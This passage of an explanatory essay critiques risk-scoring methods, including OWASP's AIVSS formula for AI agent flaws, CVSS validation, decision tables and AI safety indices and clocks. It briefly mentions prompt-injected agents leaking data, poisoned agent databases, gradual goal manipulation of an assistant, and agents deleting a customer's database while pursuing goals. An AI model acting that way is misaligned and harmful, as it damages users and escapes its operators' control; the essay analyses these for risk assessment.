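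Some of the errors can be fixed. Cox asked for caution and a clear explanation of the judgments behind a matrix, and he proposed conditions that a good matrix should meet. The most basic is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The company's matrix would meet this condition if one cell, a loss of $1 million to $10 million with a chance under 10%, were changed to Medium. No Low risk could then have an expected loss above $500,000, and every High risk would have to exceed that.

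The bottom-right cell is harder to repair because its severity has no upper limit. A 1% annual chance of losing $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, yet the matrix rates it lower than the 55% chance of losing $1.1 million. More columns would help, but the last one will always lack an upper limit, and a proposal about catastrophic risk will put its main concern there. A matrix is therefore reasonable for sorting everyday risks into rough groups, but it is a poor way to decide how much attention a rare catastrophe deserves. It also can't determine how to divide a budget, since that depends in part on what each remedy costs and how well it works.

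### OWASP's score for AI agents

Other systems replace the cells with a formula. One is AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. AI agents are AI systems that plan and act through external tools. Version 0.8 of AIVSS came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's usual way of rating the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. AIVSS keeps the CVSS severity bands, in which scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

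OWASP argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent than in ordinary software. Suppose an attacker can slip commands into a database through an input field. In a passive reporting tool that is bad enough. An autonomous agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore adds an "agentic uplift", called AARS, to the CVSS score:

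AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

The first term, 10 − CVSS, is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. Factor_Sum adds up ten ratings of the agent's characteristics, each 0, 0.5 or 1, so Factor_Sum / 10 is the share of that gap that the characteristics fill. A rating of 0 means that the agent lacks the characteristic. The other two ratings mean roughly the following:

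| Factor | Partial (0.5) | Full (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts alone only in non-critical settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Can change things, within tight limits | Has broad and powerful access |
| Language | Uses plain language to answer questions | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
| Context | Responds to a few narrow signals | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions |
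| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies within strict limits | Behaviour varies widely |
| Opacity | Logs are partial | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Remembers within one session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | Switches roles in limited ways | Takes on new roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works with one or two known agents | Takes part in complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

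The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. An assessor without better information should use 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor. The result is rounded to one decimal place.

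### Where the constants come from

OWASP sets the middle threat multiplier close to 1 on the grounds that a demonstrated attack is nearly as dangerous as a working one. Many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, and attackers can use AI to turn a demonstration into a working attack. This reasoning supports a number near 1, but not 0.97 specifically. OWASP may have taken that figure from the older CVSS 3.1, which uses 0.97 for flaws with functional exploit code.

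The 0.67 reflects the judgment that no safeguard can remove all the risk an agent adds. OWASP calls the value a "provisional anchor" that the project's contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. OWASP gives no source for 0.83, which is about halfway between 0.67 and 1.

A provisional constant can still have large effects. The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, and strong safeguards multiply it by 0.67, so a flaw with strong safeguards scores at most 6.7 and can never rate above Medium, whatever the agent controls. With a multiplier of 0.70, the same flaw could reach 7.0, which is High. Partial safeguards multiply the score by 0.83, which limits it to 8.3 and rules out a Critical rating. These limits are substantial policies that a reader could easily miss from the formula alone.

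Raising the threat multiplier from 0.97 to 1.00 can change a flaw's severity rating. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a company's public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and a Factor_Sum of 7.5. A multiplier of 0.97 gives a total of 8.9, or High, while 1.00 gives 8.95, which rounds up to 9.0, or Critical.

### Recoding "partial"

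The 0.5 for a partial rating may be the most important constant. The three levels are only ordinal, so another number between 0 and 1 would represent the assessor's judgments just as well. For example, two invented findings might both have a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

Finding A has a CVSS score of 5.0, in an agent that rates partial on all ten factors. Its Factor_Sum is 5, so the uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.43 and the final score is 7.4. Finding B has a CVSS score of 6.5, in an agent that rates full on one factor and zero on the other nine. The uplift is 3.5 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.34 and the final score is 6.8.

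If "partial" counts as 0.3 instead, Finding A's Factor_Sum drops to 3 and its uplift to 1.46. Finding B's values don't change because it has no partial ratings.

| | CVSS | Ratings | Partial = 0.5 | Partial = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 5.0 | Ten partial | 7.4, High | 6.5, Medium |
| Finding B | 6.5 | One full | 6.8, Medium | 6.8, Medium |

A security team that fixes High findings first would start with A under one coding. Under the other, it would start with B, if it started with either. The order flips when "partial" is worth about 0.38, and A leaves the High band at 0.40. The published ranking therefore relies on the claim that, on average across all ten characteristics, a limited version adds at least two-fifths as much risk as an unlimited one. That might be true of memory, but it seems less likely for tools, where the comparison is between tightly restricted access and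 broad control of a company's cloud systems. OWASP gives no evidence for or against the claim.

### The document's own caveats

OWASP devotes a section to the scale problem, warning that AIVSS scores "are not interval data", so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not equal the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells readers not to average scores across findings and to go by the severity band instead of the decimals. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical and deserve equal priority, but 6.8 and 7.2 fall in different bands, so that difference calls for action.

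This is good advice about the output, but the formula treats its inputs in the way the advice forbids. Factor_Sum / 10 averages ten ordinal ratings as if they were interval data, and subtracting the CVSS score from 10 treats that score the same way. Reading only the bands doesn't remove the problem, because Finding A changed bands when the value assigned to "partial" changed. OWASP says the decimals reflect "the mathematical rigour of the amplification calculation". That calculation is exact, but it uses a value of 0.5 that nobody measured.

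Averaging ordinal ratings can still give useful results, as Velleman and Wilkinson argued, and the choice of coding makes fairly little difference in OWASP's ten examples. When "partial" is recoded as 0.3, nine findings stay in their bands, and two adjacent findings swap places in the ranking. The tenth finding, about an attacker who gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant, drops from 7.1 to 6.9, which moves it from High to Medium. The results are fairly stable because 66 of the 100 factor ratings are full and only 21 are partial. Agents with tighter limits would have more partial ratings, so their scores would depend more on the coding.

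The examples' AIVSS scores also bunch together. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, but their AIVSS scores put seven in Critical and three in High. Anyone who follows the advice to ignore decimals therefore has seven findings tied for first place. Some bunching is natural, since the examples illustrate serious risks and assume no effective safeguards, but Cox found the same poor resolution in risk matrices.

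### Trying extreme values

Another quick check is to put extreme values into the formula. A CVSS score of 0.0 means a flaw has no impact. If all ten of an agent's factors are at their maximum, the uplift is 10 × 1 × 0.97, so this harmless flaw scores 9.7, which is rated Critical.

This happens because the formula doesn't match OWASP's description of an agent's capabilities as "force multipliers" for technical flaws. Multiplication would leave a harmless flaw harmless, but the formula adds the uplift. It also adds the most to the mildest flaws, because their scores are furthest from the top of the scale. Two of the worked examples have the same Factor_Sum of 6.5, but the compromised software library, with a CVSS score of 9.3, gains 0.4 points, while the manipulated assistant, at 2.1, gains 5.0.

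Assessors are unlikely to score a flaw that has no impact, so the extreme case may never come up. But it affects how to interpret the cases that do. OWASP says a large uplift on a low CVSS score shows that the agent's setup is the main source of risk, and recommends prioritizing limits on the agent over patching the flaw. That may well be sensible for an assistant that attackers can persuade over several weeks. But the 5.0-point uplift is not evidence for it, because any minor flaw would gain about as much if the agent had the same ratings.

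Without the formula, a team would still have the CVSS score and the ten ratings, which contain everything the assessors observed. It could still see when one finding was at least as bad as another in every respect, but it would lose the formula's ranking of mixed cases such as A and B. The formula is not decorative, because it decides those cases, but it needs some evidence that it decides them well.

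### A strange equation that passed a test

Such evidence exists for version 3 of CVSS, whose equation looks even harder to defend. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and each answer becomes a number. An attack over the internet counts as 0.85, one from a neighbouring network as 0.62, and one that requires touching the machine as 0.2. The equation combines the eight numbers, and one version raises a term to the 15th power. The official specification doesn't explain the numbers or the exponent.

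The CVSS equation has odd constants because they made it fit experts' judgments. The committee that maintains CVSS first labelled a set of real flaws by severity, from low to critical. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would reproduce the labels. They couldn't match every label, and the specification gives the error as up to 0.5 points.

In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested whether the equation fits expert judgment. They chose the 66 most common types of vulnerability, where a type is one combination of answers to the eight questions. These types cover 90% of the flaws in the national database that had version 3.1 scores. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared the types in pairs, stating which was more severe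 and whether the difference was large. They were told to use their own judgment and not the existing scores.

A voting procedure merged the twelve sets of comparisons into one ordering. Many sets of scores would fit that ordering, so Mell and colleagues looked for those closest to the real CVSS scores. The set with the smallest average difference differed from the CVSS scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.70 at most. Minimising the largest difference instead reduced it to 0.40. Only one of the 66 types was in the wrong band, with a CVSS score of 6.8 where the experts' ordering implied 7.2.

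Mell and colleagues conceded that turning ordinal categories into numbers and calculating with them is mathematically invalid in most cases. They argued that it is acceptable here if people use the scores only to rank flaws, because one can test a ranking without justifying the equation behind it. Jonathan Spring, the second author, had published some of the best-known criticism of the equation. Their argument is convincing. It shows that strange constants and invalid arithmetic are not enough reason to reject a score, and that the important question is whether somebody has compared its output with something outside the formula.

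### What the test validates

The NIST study shows that the equation's scores agree with its maintainers' judgments, but not that those judgments are right about which flaws do the most harm. The maintainers knew CVSS well, so their judgments may have followed the scores despite the instructions, and all twelve were also co-authors of the study. Two maintainers typically differed on 22.5% of the pairs and gave opposite answers on 14.4%. Mell and colleagues pointed out that the other 2,430 types that have some impact remain untested.

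Evidence from actual attacks is less favourable. In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared version 2 scores with records of exploited flaws. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random, and that whether a demonstration exploit existed was a much better guide. This doesn't contradict the NIST result, because a severe flaw may never attract an attacker. FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, says that the score measures severity and not risk, but many companies use it as a measure of risk.

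None of this validates AIVSS, which requires CVSS 4.0. That version replaced the old equation with a lookup table built from experts' comparisons, and OWASP added the uplift itself. A similar test would not take long, since the twelve CVSS experts needed about 42 hours in total. People who know AI agents could compare several dozen findings in the same way, and OWASP could then choose the value of "partial" and the other constants to fit their answers.

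### Disagreement about the inputs

Even a good equation needs consistent inputs. The NIST study gave its experts the answers to the eight questions and asked only how severe each combination was. In practice, someone first has to answer those questions from a description of the flaw.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw. The respondents often disagreed, for example about whether an attack required a user to do something. The inconsistency seemed related more to unclear questions than to the respondents' experience. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings. The share of individual ratings that changed may be lower, because each person scored several flaws, but this is still a lot of change for a system that reports scores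 with decimals.

Wunder and colleagues found that 85% of their respondents considered CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% still thought it useful. Both views are reasonable, because a shared list of questions can improve a discussion even if two people would not answer all of them the same way.

AIVSS adds ten judgments to those CVSS requires, and a small disagreement between assessors can move a finding into a different severity band. If a second assessor rated two of Finding A's ten partial factors as absent, its score would fall from 7.4 to 6.9, which is Medium. Before relying on such a score, a reader should ask whether two people have scored the same case independently and how much their scores differed.

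### Decision tables without arithmetic

An assessor can combine ordinal judgments without turning them into numbers. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed by Spring and others, the assessor answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action. OWASP is working on a version for AI agents, to be used with its scores.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft of such a tree from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. It asks three questions, each with three possible answers:

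- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or an active attack?
- **Agentic impact level:** is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy?
- **Systemic impact:** would the damage be contained, significant or critical?

The 27 combinations lead to four outcomes. A team can defer the problem, deal with it during scheduled maintenance, deal with it sooner ("out-of-cycle"), or act immediately. For example, if a flaw in a specialist agent could do significant damage but has no known exploit, the fix can wait for scheduled maintenance. After a public demonstration, the fix becomes out-of-cycle, and during an active attack it becomes immediate.

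A second table, in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, classifies an agent by its power to act, how far it adapts to its surroundings, and how predictable it is. An agent in the middle category on all three is a specialist. The agent in Finding A would probably be classified this way, and nobody would have to decide whether "partial" means 0.5 or 0.3. Assigning different numbers to the categories cannot change the outcome, because the table uses only their names. The main table also preserves their order, since a worse answer to any question never leads to a less urgent action.

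The judgments in the table are no better supported than the constants in AIVSS, and people will still disagree about whether an agent is a copilot or a specialist. The table is in effect a risk matrix with a third dimension, so it also has poor resolution. Eight of the 27 combinations call for immediate action, and the table doesn't help a team with several such problems decide which to fix first. Tables also grow quickly as factors are added, and ten factors with three levels each would need 59,049 rows. Version 3 of CVSS has 2,592 combinations, which is why its designers wanted an equation.

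When there are only a few questions, though, a table makes the judgments much easier to dispute. When a broadly autonomous agent has a publicly demonstrated flaw, CERT/CC's draft gives contained and significant damage the same "out-of-cycle" priority. A security team that finds this too lenient can change the priority for significant damage to "immediate" without affecting any other row. By contrast, changing the 0.5 in AIVSS would alter the score of almost every finding with a partial rating.

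## Checking composite safety indices

A composite index combines several indicators into one number, usually with weights. AIVSS does this for a single flaw in an AI agent, and other indices rank whole companies, models or countries. One ranking is much easier to take in than thirty separate measurements, and journalists are more likely to report it. But the number may depend on choices that most readers never see.

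The standard guide to those choices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It leaves open whether such indices are a good idea. Some statisticians think that a single figure captures something real and gets policymakers' attention. Others would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider any weights arbitrary. The handbook treats an index as a way to start a discussion and warns that a bad one can hide a serious failing in one area.

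### How builders make an index

The builder of an index first has to define what it measures. GDP is a composite defined as the value of the goods and services a country produces, and market prices supply its weights. "AI safety" has no agreed definition. It could refer to how a company behaves, how a model responds to requests, or how unlikely a catastrophe is, and these need different indicators.

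The next step is to choose the indicators. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as in an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. A country could score well on such an index by spending heavily on research, even if it produced few new products. A safety index would have the same problem if it added the size of a company's safety team to the rate at which outsiders break its safeguards.

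Some data will be missing, and the right way to fill the gaps depends on why. The handbook gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income, so filling the gaps with the average would understate how much people earn. Companies with poor safety practices may likewise be less willing to describe them. Giving the average score to a company that doesn't disclose its practices would probably overrate it, but giving it zero would assume that it is negligent just because it didn't disclose them.

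Normalisation puts indicators on a common scale, and weights determine how much each one counts. The two steps interact, which is easy to miss. Suppose a regulator ranks three companies on two percentages, the share of incidents they report on time and the share of their models that outsiders test before release. The regulator cares mostly about reporting, so it gives reporting 80% of the weight.

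| | Incidents reported | Models tested | Index | Index after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 92 | 20 | 77.6 | 80 |
| Company Q | 90 | 50 | 82.0 | 50 |
| Company R | 88 | 80 | 86.4 | 20 |

R ranks first on the original percentages, although it is the worst at reporting incidents. The companies' reporting scores differ by only 4 points, or 3.2 after weighting, while their testing scores differ by 60 points, or 12 after weighting. An indicator that hardly varies between companies has little influence on their ranking, even if its official weight is high.

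The last column uses min-max rescaling, a common method that gives the lowest company on each indicator 0 and the highest 100, and this reverses the ranking. Reporting now has the influence the regulator intended, but only because rescaling stretched the four-point gap between 88% and 92% to cover the whole scale. An index builder who considers that gap trivial should keep the original percentages and stop describing reporting as the main component.

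Correlations between indicators also affect how much each one influences the index. If the regulator added a third indicator that rose and fell with external testing, it would in effect count testing twice. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli examined six well-known composites in 2013, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. They found that an indicator's stated weight was often very different from its actual influence. Sometimes the correlations meant that no set of positive weights could have produced the intended balance.

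Aggregation combines the weighted indicators. An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root. Suppose one company scores 90 for reporting and 0 for testing, and another scores 40 for both. With equal weights, the arithmetic means are 45 and 40, so the company with 0 for testing ranks higher. The geometric means are √(90 × 0) = 0 and √(40 × 40) = 40, which reverses the ranking.

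The choice of mean depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean suits areas where it can't, just as good brakes can't make up for a missing steering wheel. The United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 for a similar reason, so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health. But geometric means are very sensitive to small errors near zero. Raising the testing score from 1 to 2 has the same proportional effect as raising it from 40 to 80, and few safety indicators are accurate enough to distinguish 1 from 2.

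The builder should then vary these choices and see how the ranking changes. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, treatment of missing data, normalisation, weights and aggregation, and publishing scores and ranks with uncertainty bounds. A reader can do a rough version in a spreadsheet. The easiest check is for dominance. If one company scores at least as well as another on every indicator and better on some, it will rank higher under any positive weights.

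### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The best-known index of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies completed.

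A panel of seven experts then graded the companies. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US GPA scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with intermediate values such as 2.3 for C+ and 1.7 for C−. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

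The last column of this table is a recalculation that uses only the published domain letters.

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published score | From letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | 1.95 |
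| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Z.ai ranks just ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the published ranking, but their letter grades imply the opposite order. The two companies have identical grades in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in governance.

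This isn't an error, because the institute averaged the underlying scores, which are more precise than the letters. It seems to round down, since it gives 2.66 a C+ and 0.65 an F, although both are closer to the next grade up. If it also rounds down for domains, an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's letters would then allow any overall score from 0.57 to about 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's any from 0.68 to about 1.12. Both published scores fall within these ranges, and the other seven companies' scores fall within theirs.

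Still, a lead of 0.01 is too small to mean anything, and ranking companies by the second decimal place is false precision. If five reviewers graded a domain and one raised a grade by one step, or 0.3, the domain score would rise by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. One reviewer's choice between a D and a D+ could therefore decide which company comes fifth.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, although its score dropped only 0.03 from the 2.31 it received in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01.

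The changes in rank in the middle of the table also need careful interpretation. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In the 2025 edition, the companies in fourth to seventh place all scored between 1.02 and 1.17, so small changes could have reordered them. Meta's gain of 0.22 is modest. xAI's loss of 0.52 is harder to dismiss, but the institute had meanwhile added indicators on safety incidents and military use and gained a new reviewer, and xAI had left its survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition. The comparison would have been cleaner if the institute had also published the new scores under the old indicators.

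### What survives a change of weights

The top of the ranking is much more robust. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better letter grade than all six other companies in every domain, so no positive weights on the domains could move Meta or any company below it into the top three. Replacing the university scale with other numbers couldn't either, as long as better grades got higher numbers.

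Anthropic's first place is nearly as secure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic leads five of the six domains and OpenAI leads risk assessment. Both companies have a C+ in risk assessment, so the letter grades don't show OpenAI's lead. Two scores that round down to C+ can differ by at most 0.4. Even if OpenAI led by that much, and the other five domains were weighted equally, it would take first place only if risk assessment counted for more than 57% of the total instead of a sixth.

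Another large gap separates Meta, at 1.32, from the five companies below it, which score from 0.33 to 0.88. This gap does depend on the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C− for current harms, while Meta has a D−. Going by the numeric values of the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms counted for about 40% of the total. Someone who mainly wants to know how today's models behave could reasonably choose that weight.

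A geometric mean would leave the top three in the same order, with scores of about 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 based on their letter grades. The other six would all get zero because each has an F for existential safety. That would be harsh on Meta and misleading, since its underlying score might be 0.6. But a geometric mean would suit a reader who thinks no amount of transparency makes up for having no credible plan to control very powerful AI.

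In the actual average, by contrast, existential safety does less than any other domain to separate the companies, as incident reporting did in the invented example. The institute deliberately gives existential safety its own domain because leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it, and the domain has the same official weight as the others. But all nine companies did badly in it, with grades from F to D+, a range of 1.3 points compared with 3.0 for governance.

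The number of indicators in a domain also affects how much each one counts. A reviewer who weighted the indicators within each domain equally would give each of the four on existential safety about 4% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%. Whistleblowing would get an eighth of the total, because three of the four governance indicators concern it. Reviewers were free to use other weights, but nobody outside the panel knows what they chose.

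Existential safety is the lowest-scoring domain overall, but this finding is less reliable than the comparisons between companies because different reviewers graded different domains, and some may be stricter than others. If the institute published the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, readers could judge how much this matters.

### What the company index measures

The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI and to track how their practices change. The index therefore mainly rates conduct and does not estimate how dangerous each company is. Mistral's last place does not mean that its models are more likely to cause a catastrophe than Anthropic's, because a careful company with very capable models might pose a greater risk than a careless one with weak models.

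Even conduct is hard to observe. The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It left out the security of model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. It also says that its measures probably understate current harm, since benchmarks miss harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. Safety culture, it adds, may get too little credit because it is hard to document.

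Some of the 37 indicators measure political positions or cooperation more than safety. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Another records whether the company filled in the institute's own survey. There are reasons to include both, but a reader who opposes such a prohibition would not consider the endorsement a measure of safety.

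So the index supports a claim like "three companies have clearly better documented safety practices than the other six", but not "Z.ai is safer than Alibaba Cloud". It also doesn't support "Anthropic is safe", because Anthropic's grade, though the highest, was a C+.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched an index with almost the same name that scores models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) bases the score on how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them.

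The Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so what it measures is narrower and easier to define. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, and it calls the current version a starting point.

The index's name implies that it measures more than refusal of harmful requests. To explain why the index is needed, Artificial Analysis cites recent incidents in which models persistently pursued their goals and caused harmful side effects. But the index would not detect an agent that deletes a customer's database while trying to fix a bug, because nobody asked the agent to do anything harmful. Artificial Analysis plans to cover sycophancy, deception and malicious use of tools in later versions. For now, "refusal index" would be a more accurate name.

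Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which may include extra filters. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety classifiers. It argues that this reflects what a motivated attacker would face. That is sensible for measuring misuse, since an attacker can leave the filters out. But a hospital that plans to run an open model behind its own filters would need a different test, because the score doesn't measure the safety of the system its patients would use.

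Artificial Analysis notes that a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals counted. Its index therefore averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusal rate because the harms are so serious.

The ranking can depend on how much more weight an index gives one component than another. In an invented example, Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 88% and answers 95%. Their scores under an ordinary weighted average are as follows.

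| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| 67% | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| 90% | 95.2 | 88.7 |

The order flips when refusals get about 71% of the weight. Both 67% and 75% could be called "refusal-weighted", and few people could explain why one is better than the other.

Putting in extreme values shows another problem with ordinary averages. Suppose an index gives 75% of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 25% to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses every request scores 75, while a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores only 72.5. A geometric mean would give the model that refuses everything a score of zero, because it answers no harmless requests.

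One way to choose a weight is to count mistakes. Suppose that on sensitive topics there are a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one. Model A would answer 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and Model B would answer 120. Model A would refuse 30,000 of the 100,000 harmless requests, and Model B would refuse 5,000. Using A therefore prevents 100 harmful answers but adds 25,000 needless refusals, or 250 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade may be very good if the requests concern biological weapons and very bad if they concern minor vandalism. The right weight depends on who is using the model and for what, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately before relying on their average.

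The two safety indices could easily disagree about a company without either being wrong. For example, a developer might publish excellent policies but sell a model that is easy to trick. A proposal that cites "the safety index" needs to specify which one and what it measures.

### A clock that measures no time

Some indices use a unit that corresponds to nothing. The business school IMD runs a clock on which midnight represents the point where "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" becomes dangerous to humanity. IMD took the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to warn about nuclear war.

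IMD set its clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later, IMD (2025) moved it from 24 to 20 minutes, the largest single change up to then. On 16 March 2026, IMD (2026) announced the latest setting, 18 minutes, for reasons that included a rush of new models, the spread of AI agents, and military use.

The clock's minutes have no defined meaning, so nobody can say how much risk one minute represents, or whether the four-minute move reflected twice as much new danger as the two-minute move. The clock advanced 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight around September 2028. This calculation is silly, but readers may naturally make it when risk is shown on a clock face, and they can't use the definition of a minute to show why it is wrong, because there isn't one.

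IMD says its *AI Safety Clock* combines expert opinion with a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. These numbers show how much material IMD collects, but not how it turns that material into minutes on the clock. IMD contrasts this "more rigorous approach" with famous researchers' probabilities of disaster, which it calls speculative. Those probabilities may be poor, but readers can compare them with one another.

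Elsewhere, IMD calls the clock symbolic, says that it doesn't predict uncontrolled AI, and describes its numbers as a way to highlight trends and start discussions. The clock may work well for that purpose, because newspapers will report that it has moved, and IMD's accompanying articles list specific developments that readers can check. But the minutes are decorative by the deletion test, since replacing "18 minutes to midnight" with "we think the risk has grown since October" would leave IMD's argument just as strong. A policy proposal therefore shouldn't cite the clock's setting as evidence.

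### When invented indices work

An invented index can still be useful, and medicine has a good example. In the early 1950s Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist in New York, wanted doctors to pay more attention to babies in the first minute after birth. She chose five signs that staff could check without equipment and had them score each one 0, 1 or 2.

- Heart rate: absent, below 100 beats a minute, or above 100
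- Breathing: absent, weak or irregular, or strong
- Muscle tone: limp, some movement, or active
- Response to stimulation: none, a grimace, or a cry
- Colour: blue or pale, blue only in the hands and feet, or pink all over

The Apgar score adds up a newborn's ratings on five signs to give a total from 0 to 10. Almost all the criticisms in the previous sections apply to it. The ratings are ordinal, the weights are equal for no deep reason, and nobody showed that a pink body is worth as much as a strong heartbeat. But the scores are still very informative. In Apgar's first paper on the score, from 1953, 14% of the babies who scored 0 to 2 died, compared with 1.1% of those who scored 3 to 7 and 0.13% of those who scored 8 to 10.

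In 2001 Brian Casey, Donald McIntire and Kenneth Leveno tested the Apgar score, taken five minutes after birth, on more than 150,000 births at a Dallas hospital. Among babies born at term, 244 in 1,000 of those who scored 0 to 3 died in their first month, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 of those who scored 7 to 10. A low score was a much stronger sign of danger than a laboratory measurement showing very acidic blood in the umbilical cord. Doctors' organisations warn against using the score to predict a particular child's later development, and skin colour, one of the signs it rates, is harder to judge in babies with darker skin.

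The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a more general reason to take crude sums seriously. "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979) compared human judgment with simple formulas that used the same information. A formula is "improper" if nobody has fitted its weights to the data, for instance because they are all equal. Dawes put the variables on a common scale, gave each the right sign and added them up.

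Equal-weight sums are often more accurate than expert judgment. When clinical psychologists used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis, their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnosis, while an equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.34. An admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a graduate programme had a correlation of 0.19 with faculty ratings of the same students some years later, while an equal-weight sum of three facts about each applicant had a correlation of 0.48.

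The equal-weight sum of admissions facts even did better than weights fitted by regression, which reached only 0.38 when tested on new students. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, especially when it is small. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't fitted to the sample. With plenty of data, fitted weights can still predict better, as they did for the diagnoses, where regression reached 0.46.

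One of Dawes's examples has only two variables. He and a colleague took the rate at which couples made love and subtracted the rate at which they argued. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happily married couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. The index worked even though no theory of marriage justifies giving the two rates equal weight.

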